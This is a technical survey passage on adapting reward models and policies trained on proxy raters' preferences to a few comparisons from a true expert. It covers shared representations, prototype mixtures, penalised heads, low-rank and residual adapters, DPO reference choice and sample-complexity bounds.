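The policy route's guarantee relies on the conditions on level sets and images, and the route also needs varied responses. If every comparison is between a blood test and painkillers, the labels determine one number per patient and the policy has no advantage over a scalar reward. One proxy policy is therefore the efficient choice in a narrow field where raters compare many kinds of answer and group the prompts correctly.

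### A theorem about user diversity

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to establish exactly how much diversity learning from several people requires. There are finitely many users, and user $i$ has the reward

$$R_i(x,y) = \lambda_i \cdot h(x,y)$$

with a shared representation $h$ and a personal head $\lambda_i$. Users choose from a small set of responses according to a generalised Bradley-Terry model. The measure of error is regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends the response that its current estimate ranks highest instead of the one that is truly best for that user.

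The diversity condition compares the true model with alternatives that have almost the same heads but a different representation. Let $g$ be the difference between the two representations, after subtracting each one's average over responses, and let $G$ be the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top$ over users. Then

$$\mathbb E[g^\top G\, g] = \mathbb E[(\lambda_i \cdot g)^2]$$

is the average squared change in users' scores. The condition requires this quantity to stay above some positive constant for every alternative that would recommend worse responses, however close its heads are to the true ones. In other words, a mistake in the representation that matters for recommendations must also show up in somebody's scores. Kang proves that a full-rank $G$ is sufficient. This means that the heads span every feature direction, which takes at least as many users as there are features.

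The main theorem concerns a greedy learner that refits the representation and heads after each comparison, then draws new responses from the updated policy. The theorem assumes a compact class of models and a minimum gap between each user's best response and the next best. If the diversity condition holds, the learner's total regret stays below a fixed constant however long it runs. Kang states that if the condition fails, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. This would happen because two models with different recommendations predict nearly the same choices, so the learner cannot tell quickly enough which is right.

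The claim that diversity is necessary is hard to reconcile with another theorem in the same paper. For learning from a fixed dataset, Kang proves without assuming diversity that every model with worse recommendations than the true model has an expected loss higher by at least a fixed amount. If diversity failed, some of these models would have scores, and therefore losses, arbitrarily close to the true model's. That would contradict the theorem, so the condition apparently never fails under the paper's assumptions. The minimum gap probably explains this, because when every user's favourite response leads by a fixed margin, very small errors in the scores cannot change the recommendation.

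Diversity still matters when reusing a proxy. Kang measures regret on the users who supplied the training data, but the experienced doctor is a new user. An error in a direction that no student doctor or nurse cares about does not worsen their recommendations or show up in their choices, but it can ruin the expert's recommendations. For a new objective, the goal should be a full-rank $G$, which is equivalent to the matrix $A$ having rank $k$.

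Kang's simulations support the positive half of the theorem. They use 10 users, 10 features and 100 prompts with 100 possible responses for each user. Over 400,000 rounds, almost all the regret occurs early, and the total then levels off. In a separate test on fixed datasets with 10, 50 or 100 users, regret falls roughly exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. The long runs all use one instance with diverse users, so they do not show what happens when users are too similar.

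### Learning a few prototypes

Training a separate head for every rater wastes labels if raters resemble one another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each person as a mixture of $K$ prototypes, which the model learns together with a shared space. In one version, PAL-A, a prototype is an ideal point in that space. A person's own ideal point comes from a weighted average of the prototypes, and they prefer whichever response lies closer to it. In the other version, PAL-B, a prototype is a function $g_k$ that turns the prompt into a direction, and the reward is

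$$r_i(x,y) = \Big\langle f(y), \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} g_k(x) \Big\rangle$$

The map $f$ places responses in the shared space. The weights $w_k^{(i)}$ belong to person $i$, are never negative and sum to one.

Training starts from random values. For each comparison in a batch, the model computes that person's weighted average, the gap between the two responses' scores and the loss. It then updates the shared map, the prototypes and the personal weights together. For a new person, the developer freezes the map and prototypes and fits only that person's weights, which amount to a single free number when there are two prototypes. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with enough people in the training data, the number of labels needed per person grows with $K$, not with the embedding size.

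The main language test uses pairs of Reddit summaries with artificial preferences, where a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. A PAL-B model with two prototypes correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for people in the training data, and 91.6% for new people after ten labels from each. A personalised form of DPO scored 91.1% for people in the training data and about 55% for new people. But that method treats all new people alike, so the comparison for new people mostly shows the value of having ten labels from each person.

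The test is also easy by the matrix argument, because preferences for length and for brevity are the same direction with opposite signs. $A$ therefore has rank one, and the ten labels only need to determine the sign. An image experiment has a similar structure, with one group preferring red filters and the other blue. PAL reached 95.2% on it, against 75.4% for a single shared reward model. These results show that PAL can separate people who disagree, but they don't show that its features transfer to a new kind of objective.

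Chen and colleagues trained a 6.3-million-parameter network on top of a frozen image-text model, using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images. The network predicted 70.5% of choices on test pairs that did not overlap with earlier training data, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, an established 986-million-parameter reward model. But a single prototype was enough to beat PickScore. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to raters make such datasets uniform. If so, more labels from such datasets would add little diversity.

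The main obstacle to using PAL for a better objective is that it can only form weighted averages of its prototypes. Chen and colleagues note that it cannot represent a new person who falls outside the region the prototypes enclose. In the nurse example, the expert's reward has a coefficient of −0.2 on the students' reward, so no weighted average of the two groups' rewards reproduces it. A developer who expects the true objective to be better than every proxy, rather than a compromise between them, should let the adapter use negative weights and weights above one.

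### Sharing features across groups

In the medical case, the expert supplied 200 of 10,200 labels, about 2%. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, study a similar imbalance between a majority and a minority of raters. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group, then optimises the policy for the worst-off group. When the minority has few labels, its reward model is poor, so MaxMin-RLHF optimises the policy for the wrong target.

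SharedRep-RLHF keeps the worst-off objective but changes the reward model. It gives group $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = \varphi(x,y) \cdot B w_u$$

Here $\varphi$ is an embedding, typically from a frozen language model, and $B$ is a matrix with $K$ columns that all groups share. Each group's weights $w_u$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training fits $B$ and all the weights together, scoring each comparison with the weights of the group that made it. So the scarce labels help shape the shared features, whereas in the two-stage procedure they affect only the adapter.

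Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with artificial groups. In a film-review task, the majority wants short text, while the minority gives 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In a school mathematics task, both groups give 20% weight to correct answers, but the majority otherwise wants brevity, while the minority wants detailed, Socratic explanations. The table shows the minority's average score under the final policy.

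| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Policy trained on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

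Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Separate models also did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. More data should not make them worse, so chance in training probably explains part of the differences. In a dialogue test with a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329.

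The theory behind these gains is weaker than the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for each group's reward that shrinks with the total number of comparisons, regardless of how many come from that group. This cannot hold in general, because a group with one label would then get as accurate a reward as a group with a million. Even if the shared features are excellent, one label is not enough to determine the group's weights.

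The experiments have two groups and at least two columns in $B$. If the embedding is frozen, each group can have its own column of $B$, so the shared model can express everything that two separate linear heads can, and its lowest possible loss is the same. Any advantage of the shared model must come from how training approaches the solution, or from sharing in the layers below. The factorisation saves labels only when there are more groups than columns. With 50 groups and five columns, for example, all 50 rewards must lie in a five-dimensional space, and every group's labels help to locate it. The matrix argument therefore requires at least $k$ different proxies to identify the features, and more than $k$ for sharing to save labels.

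### Representations without preference labels

All of these methods use people's preferences to learn which features matter. Another way to learn this is to ask people which things are alike. In *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues showed people three robot trajectories and asked which two were most similar. They trained an embedding that places similar trajectories close together, then used preferences to learn rewards on top of it.

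Similarity judgements do not depend on any particular reward, so they can preserve features that a single objective would leave out. The student doctors could also provide them, by saying which two of three patients have the same kind of complaint without recommending anything. However, similarity labels are an extra expense, and people may judge by features irrelevant to the task, such as the patients' ages.

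In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) pool the recorded movements of simulated robots from all users and train an encoder to predict how the robot's state will change in the next time step. This step uses no human judgements. They then freeze the encoder and fit a small number of reward decoders to labels that mark short movement segments as good or bad.

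Each decoder serves a cluster of users, and the method finds the clusters as it trains. It assigns every user to the decoder that best fits their labels, refits each decoder mainly on its own users, and repeats. When refitting, it gives users from other clusters a small weight to prevent a decoder with few users from overfitting.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with 30 scripted users who give different weights to three properties of movement, such as stability and energy use. With 50 labels per user and five clusters, the method scored 0.54 on a standard measure of cluster quality whose maximum is 1. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had the true features. Replacing the pretrained encoder with an ordinary network reduced users' average satisfaction on all four robots, from 0.766 to 0.643 on one and only from 0.798 to 0.784 on another.

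Unlabelled data are easy to collect, and errors in the preference labels cannot distort the representation. But an encoder trained on movement keeps the properties that help to predict movement. That was enough for the scripted users, whose preferences depended on those properties. It might not be enough for someone whose robotic exoskeleton hurts, if the recorded state contains nothing related to pain. Pretrained language models have a similar strength and weakness. They learn their features by predicting text, and those features may only weakly represent a distinction that matters to the expert.

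### Spending the proxy budget

These sources can be combined, and a pretrained language model usually provides the first for free. The developer still has to choose how to spend the budget for proxy labels. With enough money for 10,000 judgements, they could buy all of them from student doctors, or about 3,300 each from student doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Splitting the budget may add two more directions to the representation, but it makes the estimate of each group's reward about 1.7 times as noisy, because error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

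For a reward model, splitting the budget across the three groups is usually better than collecting more data from one group if their preferences really differ, because extra data from one group cannot supply a direction that its reward lacks. Splitting is a poor choice if the correlation matrix from a small trial shows that the groups have nearly the same preferences. For a policy like that of Zhu and colleagues, it may be more useful to spend the money on having the student doctors compare a wider range of treatments.

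A developer can also obtain several objectives from a single pool of raters. The same student doctors can judge the same pairs by different criteria, such as which answer is safer, which is clearer and which would relieve the patient sooner. This gives the developer some control over the directions, but it requires knowing in advance which criteria the expert uses. Existing datasets may also contain several objectives if they record who made each judgement.

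## Choosing and fitting the adapter on true preferences

The developer has already trained a model on the student doctors' labels and now has, say, 200 comparisons from the experienced doctor. Fitting an adapter to these comparisons is often no harder than fitting a logistic regression. The harder part is choosing an adapter large enough to express what the doctor wants but small enough for 200 labels to determine its parameters.

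### The procedure in order

1. Freeze the proxy-trained model. Run every prompt and response in the expert's comparisons through it once and save the features.
2. Choose where to attach the adapter: to the proxy's score, to the final features, or inside the body. The later it attaches, the less there is to learn, but an adapter cannot use information that the model discarded before that point.
3. Choose its size, starting with the smallest adapter that could plausibly express the expert's preferences.
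4. Fit it to the expert's comparisons by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or the DPO loss for a policy.
5. Add a penalty that keeps the adapter close to a sensible default, usually the proxy itself.
6. Compare the candidates on true comparisons that played no part in the fit. The unadapted proxy should be one of the candidates.

The table lists the main adapters for a reward model. The counts are based on 4,096 features, weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, and rank 8 for the last two rows.

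| Adapter | New reward or layer | Numbers to fit | Changes the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled proxy score | $c\,\tilde r$ | 1 | No |
| Combination of $m$ proxy scores | $c_1\tilde r_1 + \dots + c_m\tilde r_m$ | $m$ | No |
| New linear head | $w \cdot h$ | 4,096 | No |
| Old head plus a penalised deviation | $(\tilde w + \delta)\cdot h$ | 4,096 | No |
| Low-rank update of one matrix | $W + BA$ | 65,536 | Yes |
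| Residual-stream module at one layer | $h + W^{\uparrow}W^{\downarrow}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$ | about 65,536 | Yes |

Step 6 needs care because there are so few labels. If the developer sets aside 40 of the 200 comparisons, an accuracy of 75% on them has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. Five-fold cross-validation reduces this to about 3 points by fitting the adapter five times, each time holding out a different fifth, so that every label is used once for checking. The developer should split the folds by prompt rather than by comparison, because otherwise the same response can appear in both the training and held-out data, and the adapter can memorize that it won. This process must not use the final test labels.

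Formatting errors can also invalidate the comparison. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe, an earlier method for fitting reward models to individuals. They found that its released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% after they fixed the formatting. The code also used a column from an internal layer as the pretrained reward head. A developer can catch that kind of mistake by checking, before fitting anything, that the frozen model with its old head still performs as well as before.

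### A worked example with three features

Suppose the frozen model has three features: correctness, clarity and length. The proxy weights are $(1, 1, 2)$, so the raters care most about length. The true weights are $(3, 1, 0)$. Here are three answers to one question:

| Answer | Features | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, unclear, short | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| B: wrong, unclear, long | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
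| C: wrong, clear, short | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The difference between A and B is $(1, 0, -1)$. The proxy gives A a probability of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ of beating B, but the true probability is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. The difference between C and B is $(0, 1, -1)$. The proxy again gives C a probability of 0.27 of beating B, but the true probability is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

An adapter whose only input is the proxy score has to treat A and C alike, however flexible it is. If the two comparisons are equally common, it minimizes its loss by predicting 84% for both. It can only predict 50% for A against C, but the expert prefers A 88% of the time.

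A new head on the three features can separate them. Start from the proxy's weights and show the head one comparison in which the expert chose A over B. The gradient step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-p)\,\Delta h$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the expert's choice, $\Delta h$ is the feature difference and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 1$ the weights move from $(1, 1, 2)$ to $(1.73, 1, 1.27)$. The prediction for A over B rises from 27% to 61%, while the prediction for C over B rises only to 43%.

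However, even unlimited comparisons of these two kinds would not determine the head's weights. They fix the correctness weight minus the length weight at 3, and the clarity weight minus the length weight at 1. Adding the same number to all three weights changes neither difference, so the penalty decides which weights are chosen. A weak penalty that pulls the weights towards zero gives $(1.67, -0.33, -1.33)$, which fits the expert's choices perfectly but prefers the less clear of two otherwise equal answers. A weak pull towards the proxy's weights gives the true weights, $(3, 1, 0)$, but only because the proxy and true weights happen to have the same sum.

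To fix this, the developer should choose pairs in which the features vary separately. For example, if the expert also judges pairs that differ only in length, and prefers the longer answer half the time, the length weight must be zero and the other two weights can then be determined. Pairs sampled from one model may not vary this way, since its longer answers may also tend to be clearer.

### A new head on learned features

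The example assumes that the features are already good. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested a case in which a model has to learn them first. Their reward-feature model, like Kang's model, gives user $h$ a personal head $w_h$ on shared features $\phi$:

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), w_h \rangle$$

For a new user, the developer freezes $\phi$ and fits only $w_h$, using logistic regression on feature differences. This problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima.

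Barreto and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with simulated raters. They defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and each rater likes or dislikes each one. Without being given these properties, the model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 raters. They then adapted the model to 500 new simulated users.

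| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model with no adaptation scored 62.6%, better than the adapted model with five or fewer comparisons. The adapted model's score rose much more between five and ten comparisons than in the steps on either side, so the exact break-even point is uncertain. When labels are very scarce, the adapter should fall back on the proxy, which a plain new head doesn't do.

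Barreto and colleagues also fitted a new linear head to the ordinary reward model's features, using ten comparisons from each user. The new head scored 62.9%, no better than the old one. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters do not capture how people differ. This agrees with the earlier argument that one objective guarantees only one direction in the representation. But the comparison is not quite conclusive, because the new head had 1,024 weights instead of 32 and was trained with a very small learning rate on only about 384 examples per user, counting repeats. A logistic regression run to convergence, with a well-chosen penalty, might have scored higher with the same features.

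Larger adapters did worse. When Barreto and colleagues refitted a small neural network along with the users' weights, accuracy was 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five. Even with 100 comparisons per user, these figures rose only to 57.1% and 56.2%.

Barreto and colleagues also ran a less artificial test, using eight public reward models in place of people. They trained on seven, adapted to the eighth with 50 comparisons, and repeated this with each model held out in turn. They did the same with ten reward models on another dataset. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. These reward models learned from human preferences, so their disagreements are probably more realistic than a dislike of adverbs. However, the test kept only comparisons on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority, and adaptation helps more on those than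 on ordinary data.

### Penalising departures from the old head

To make an adapter fall back on a default, one can write the new head as the old one plus a deviation. For $n$ comparisons by one expert, the objective is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big((\tilde w + \delta)\cdot \Delta h_i\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

A very large $\lambda$ leaves the proxy unchanged, and a very small one allows an entirely new head. Cross-validation selects a value between these extremes. The head keeps the proxy's weights in directions that the expert's comparisons do not cover.

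Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, applies this idea to many people at once. A frozen reward model turns each response into an embedding $e(x,y)$, and user $u$ has the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

The matrix $V$ contains $K$ shared directions, $\bar w$ describes the whole population, and $\delta_u$ describes how one user differs from it. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings and $K = 8$, the shared part has about 33,000 parameters and each user adds eight. Separate penalties apply to $\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2$ and to the average of $\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$. Penalising these products makes sense because scaling $V$ up and the weights down would reduce a penalty on the weights alone without changing any reward.

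The weights can be negative, which matters when people disagree outright. On simulated users with opposing tastes, this method reached 89% accuracy with a single shared direction. LoRe, which requires non-negative weights that sum to one, scored 51% with a single direction.

The results on real people were much less encouraging. Eldagla and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences collected in five countries, with features from a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. They fitted the shared part to the preferences of 140 people, then fitted only a personal deviation for each of 60 others.

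| Comparisons from each new person | Shared head only | With personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The personal term never helped. Among people whose data had shaped the shared part, removing the term changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even for those with more than 200 comparisons. The method can find personal differences when they are large. In the main simulation, each user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, while one common direction predicted only 52%. So either the real differences were small, or the frozen features did not contain them in a form a linear head could use.

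For a developer with a proxy-trained reward model, the shared head is the more useful part of this experiment. The reward model's original head scored 63.8% on the 60 new people. A new shared head, trained on the same frozen features with many thousands of comparisons from the target population, scored 66.6%. Adding five to fifty comparisons from one person did not improve the predictions further.

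That gain probably depended on regularisation. In a separate run on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in 75 countries, the original head scored 59.0% and the new shared head 63.3%. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted a single direction to the same training data by logistic regression, and it scored 57.6%, worse than no adaptation. The shared head is also a single direction and no more expressive, so the difference must come from how they fitted it, most likely from the penalty. On Community Alignment, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons and 61% of new ones, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%.

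To judge how far an adapter has moved, it is better to compare the old and new heads' scores than their weights, because very different weights can produce similar rewards when features are correlated. On Community Alignment, the cosine similarity between the two heads' weights was only 0.05, but the correlation between their scores was 0.75.

### Low-rank updates

These adapters take only the frozen last-layer features as input, so they can't recover a distinction missing from that layer, such as morning versus evening headaches. But an earlier layer may still contain the distinction, since the words are in the prompt, and an adapter inside the model's body can carry it through to the score.

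The usual choice is a low-rank update, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It replaces a frozen matrix $W$ with

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d_1$ rows and $k$ columns, and $A$ has $k$ rows and $d_2$ columns. The update has $k(d_1+d_2)$ parameters, against $d_1 d_2$ in the original matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $k = 8$, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million. One of the two factors starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the proxy model.

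The drawback is that the features change, so the developer cannot save the final features once and reuse them. The problem is also no longer convex, and there are still hundreds of parameters for each of the expert's labels. The developer then has to rely on small steps and early stopping for much of the regularization that a penalty provides for a linear head. The old proxy head may also stop being meaningful, because its inputs have changed.

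*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) reduces the number of parameters by sharing one factor between users. User $i$ has the update $BW_i$, where $B$ is fitted to everyone's data and $W_i$ only to that user's. For $N$ users this takes $k(d_1 + Nd_2)$ parameters, compared with $Nk(d_1+d_2)$ for separate updates. With square matrices, the saving is 40% for five users and stays below half for any number of users. A new user who inherits $B$ still has $kd_2$ parameters to fit, or 32,768 in the example above.

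Their error bound shows the same limit. One term shrinks as the total number of comparisons across all users grows. Another is roughly $kd_2/N_p$, where $N_p$ is the number of comparisons from each user, so other users' data does not reduce it. With the expert's 200 labels, this ratio is 164, far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. A third term remains even with unlimited data, unless the users' true updates share the $k$ directions in $B$.

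Liu and colleagues tested their method on the five most prolific raters in a dataset of Reddit summaries, each with 5,373 training comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their best variant correctly predicted 74.65% of choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the best variant reached 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. These gains are small, and a different variant did best on each model. Both variants first trained one update on all the raters' data and then split it into personal ones, which resembles learning from a proxy first. But having thousands of labels from each person makes the task much easier than having only the expert's 200.

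### Corrections to the residual stream

An adapter can also change the features while leaving every weight matrix alone. A transformer passes information between layers through the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, insert small modules that add their own correction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,W^{\uparrow}W^{\downarrow}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$$

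Here LN rescales the features to a standard range, $W^{\downarrow}$ compresses them to $r$ numbers, $W^{\uparrow}$ expands those back to width $d$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Each module has about $2dr$ parameters. Since $W^{\uparrow}$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

Ekin and colleagues compared LARA with LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 2.4 million and 2.2 million trainable parameters respectively. After DPO on 512 comparisons, LARA ranked 62.5% of 256 held-out pairs correctly and LoRA 61.3%, against 55% for the frozen model. The adapters differ by only three pairs, so the test shows no difference in accuracy. LoRA had the lower loss on those pairs, 0.67 against 0.76. If these are plain DPO losses, LARA's is higher than the 0.69 of a model that predicts 50% every time, because LARA was far too confident when it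 was wrong. The frozen model had not been specifically trained on a proxy, so the experiment does not test the transfer from proxy to true preferences.

This design lets the developer multiply the correction by a number $\gamma$ after training. At $\gamma = 0$ the model is the original, at $\gamma = 1$ it is fully adapted, and values in between give a partial adaptation. When labels are scarce, choosing $\gamma$ on held-out true comparisons can undo some overfitting and takes little compute. Values above 1 are risky. In a test on computer code, tripling the correction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 1.7 to 219 with six modules, but only from 2.0 to 5.5 with one. Ekin and colleagues present this control as something LoRA lacks, but the developer can scale a LoRA update in the same way as long as it has not been merged into the weights.

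### Fitting a policy's adapter with DPO

For a policy, the adapter of Zhu and colleagues turns a prompt's $D+1$ weights, $p$, into new ones. A convenient form is

$$\bar\pi(p) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + f(p)\big)$$

where $f$ is a small network whose last layer starts at zero. If none of the weights is exactly zero, the adapter initially returns $p$ unchanged, so training starts from the proxy policy. With $D = 10$ and one hidden layer of 32 units, $f$ has 747 parameters. The developer can save the encoder's output for each prompt, but has to run the decoder at every training step, because the DPO loss needs the probabilities of whole responses.

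DPO also needs a reference policy, and the obvious choice is wrong here. Ekin and colleagues use the frozen model with its adapters switched off, which saves memory because no second model is necessary. But if the frozen model is a proxy policy, its probabilities already include the proxy reward. Write $\pi_0$ for the model before any preference training, $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward and $r^\dagger$ for the true one. With the proxy policy as reference, the best policy for the true comparisons is proportional to

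$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{r^\dagger(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{(\tilde r(x,y) + r^\dagger(x,y))/\beta}$$

If the proxy policy is the reference, the two rewards add up. In the three-feature example, the result would have weights $(4, 2, 2)$ and still favour long answers, even with unlimited expert data. With $\pi_0$ as the reference, the weights are $(3, 1, 0)$. So the adapter should start from the proxy policy, but the loss should measure changes from the original model, $\pi_0$. This assumes that the adapter can express the true policy. If it can't, the outcome also depends on which responses the dataset compares.

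### Adapting from examples without a new head

A large language model can also judge responses directly, and the expert's examples can then steer its judgement without adding a new head. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to do this using the model's activations. The developer turns each of up to 130 examples into a question about whether a response meets some criterion. The developer then averages the last-token output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, across the examples. A 600-step search selects the heads whose averages are most useful. To score a new response, the developer inserts these averages at the selected heads and asks the model whether the response meets the criterion. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

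The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits a yes-or-no decision for each of several hundred attention heads. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.2% with this method, 72.0% when asked to judge without examples, and 74.6% with eight examples in the prompt. A similar-sized LLaVA model scored 68.8%, 57.9% and 50.7% respectively. The comparison favours the method because it had far more examples than the prompts did. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, the Qwen model scored 57.1% with the method and 61.4% with eight examples in the prompt.

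The same paper introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark for biases such as a preference for long answers, and reports that the method outperforms GPT-4o on it. But this result is hard to interpret because the longer answer in the length test is always incorrect, both in the 80 adaptation examples and in the 920 test pairs. A judge that learned to prefer short answers, such as one with weights $(0, 0, -1)$ in the three-feature example, would score perfectly without assessing correctness. A better test would also include pairs in which the longer answer is correct.

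The simplest alternative is to put the expert's choices in the prompt and let the model infer the rest. Barreto and colleagues tried this by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices each from a simulated user. Both models did about as well as chance. When the simulated user cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 62.0% with ten examples and 63.4% with none, so it was apparently relying on what it had already learned about helpfulness. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may use examples better.

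Some of the difficulty would remain for any model. Ten binary choices can produce at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different patterns of answers, but this simulation has $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible users. If all users judge the same ten pairs, no method can identify more than an eighth of them exactly, whether it reads the choices in a prompt or fits a head to them. This limit assumes the choices are the only information about the user. A written explanation from the expert could provide much more than one bit per example. The limit also applies only to exact identification, and predicting most of a user's choices is easier. The reward-feature model predicted choices correctly 70.5% of the time after ten comparisons, so the examples contained useful information that the prompted models missed.

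Test-time training combines the two approaches by updating a few parameters on the user's examples at the time of use. Barreto and colleagues describe their own adaptation this way in their theoretical analysis. When a new user arrives, the system collects some comparisons, solves the logistic regression and predicts with the resulting weights. This is practical for a service with thousands of users because each user needs only 32 numbers. A developer with a single expert can fit the weights once and store them.

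## Estimating how many true preferences are needed

So far the number of comparisons from the experienced doctor has been fixed at 200, but a developer usually has to decide how many to pay for. Theory can show what that number depends on and how fast it grows, but the developer has to run a pilot to estimate the number itself.

### Counting the candidates

Zhu and colleagues base their bounds on covering numbers. Training picks one policy from a set of candidates, and the more varied the set, the more likely that some bad candidate fits the labels by luck. The set is infinite, so they count representatives rather than the candidates themselves. The covering number at resolution $\delta$ is the smallest number of representatives needed for every candidate to lie within distance $\delta$ of one of them.

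An adapter with $D = 1$ maps one number between 0 and 1 to another. If we divide the inputs into 10 cells and the outputs into 10 levels, an adapter that changes slowly is roughly constant within each cell. There are then 10 choices for each of 10 cells, which gives $10^{10}$ representative adapters. With $D = 2$, there are 100 cells and 100 possible outputs for each, which gives $100^{100}$. In general, the natural logarithm of the count is $D \cdot 10^D \cdot \ln 10$, which is 23 for one dimension, 460 for two and $2.3 \times 10^{11}$ for ten.

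The number of labels depends on this logarithm. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the chance that one candidate's average loss on $n$ labels is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For $N$ candidates, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $N$ times as large. Keeping it below $\omega$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\omega)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

labels. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.05$, the ten-cell grid gives about 1,300 labels for one dimension, 23,000 for two and $10^{13}$ for ten.

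### The two theorems

Theorem 5 in the 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues does this count for the adapter, with a much finer grid:

$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{D}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{96\,L_\phi \lVert\Theta\rVert_p L_{\bar\pi}\sqrt D}{\epsilon}\right)^{D} \log\frac{96\,L_\phi\lVert\Theta\rVert_p\sqrt D}{\epsilon} - \log\omega\right)$$

- $n$ is the number of true comparisons, and $\Omega$ means "at least on the order of", leaving out constant factors.
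- $\epsilon$ is the largest gap, over all candidate policies, between the DPO loss on the labels and the loss on unlimited data.
- $\omega$ is the probability that some candidate exceeds this gap.
- $D$ is the dimension of the policy's code.
- $L_\phi$ and $L_{\bar\pi}$ are the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the adapter, which limit how fast their outputs can change.
- $\lVert\Theta\rVert_p$ is the most by which the linear map can stretch a vector, measured in the $p$-norm.

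Theorem 6 covers a learner with no proxy data, who has to learn the policy from a general-purpose embedding of the prompt:

$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{D'}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{48\,L_\phi \lVert\Theta\rVert_p L_{\bar\pi}E'\sqrt{D'}}{\epsilon}\right)^{D'} \log\frac{48\,L_\phi\lVert\Theta\rVert_p L_{\bar\pi}E'\sqrt{D'}}{\epsilon} - \log\omega\right)$$

Here $D'$ is the dimension of the embedding and $E'$ is a factor that depends on $p$ and $D'$. Zhu and colleagues assume that $D'$ is much larger than $D$, and $E'$ much larger than 1. The table sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and all other constants, including $E'$, to 1. The term $-\log \omega$ is too small to matter.

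| Dimension | Adapter (Theorem 5) | No proxy data (Theorem 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.7 \times 10^9$ | $6.0 \times 10^8$ |
| 10 | $5.3 \times 10^{38}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{35}$ |

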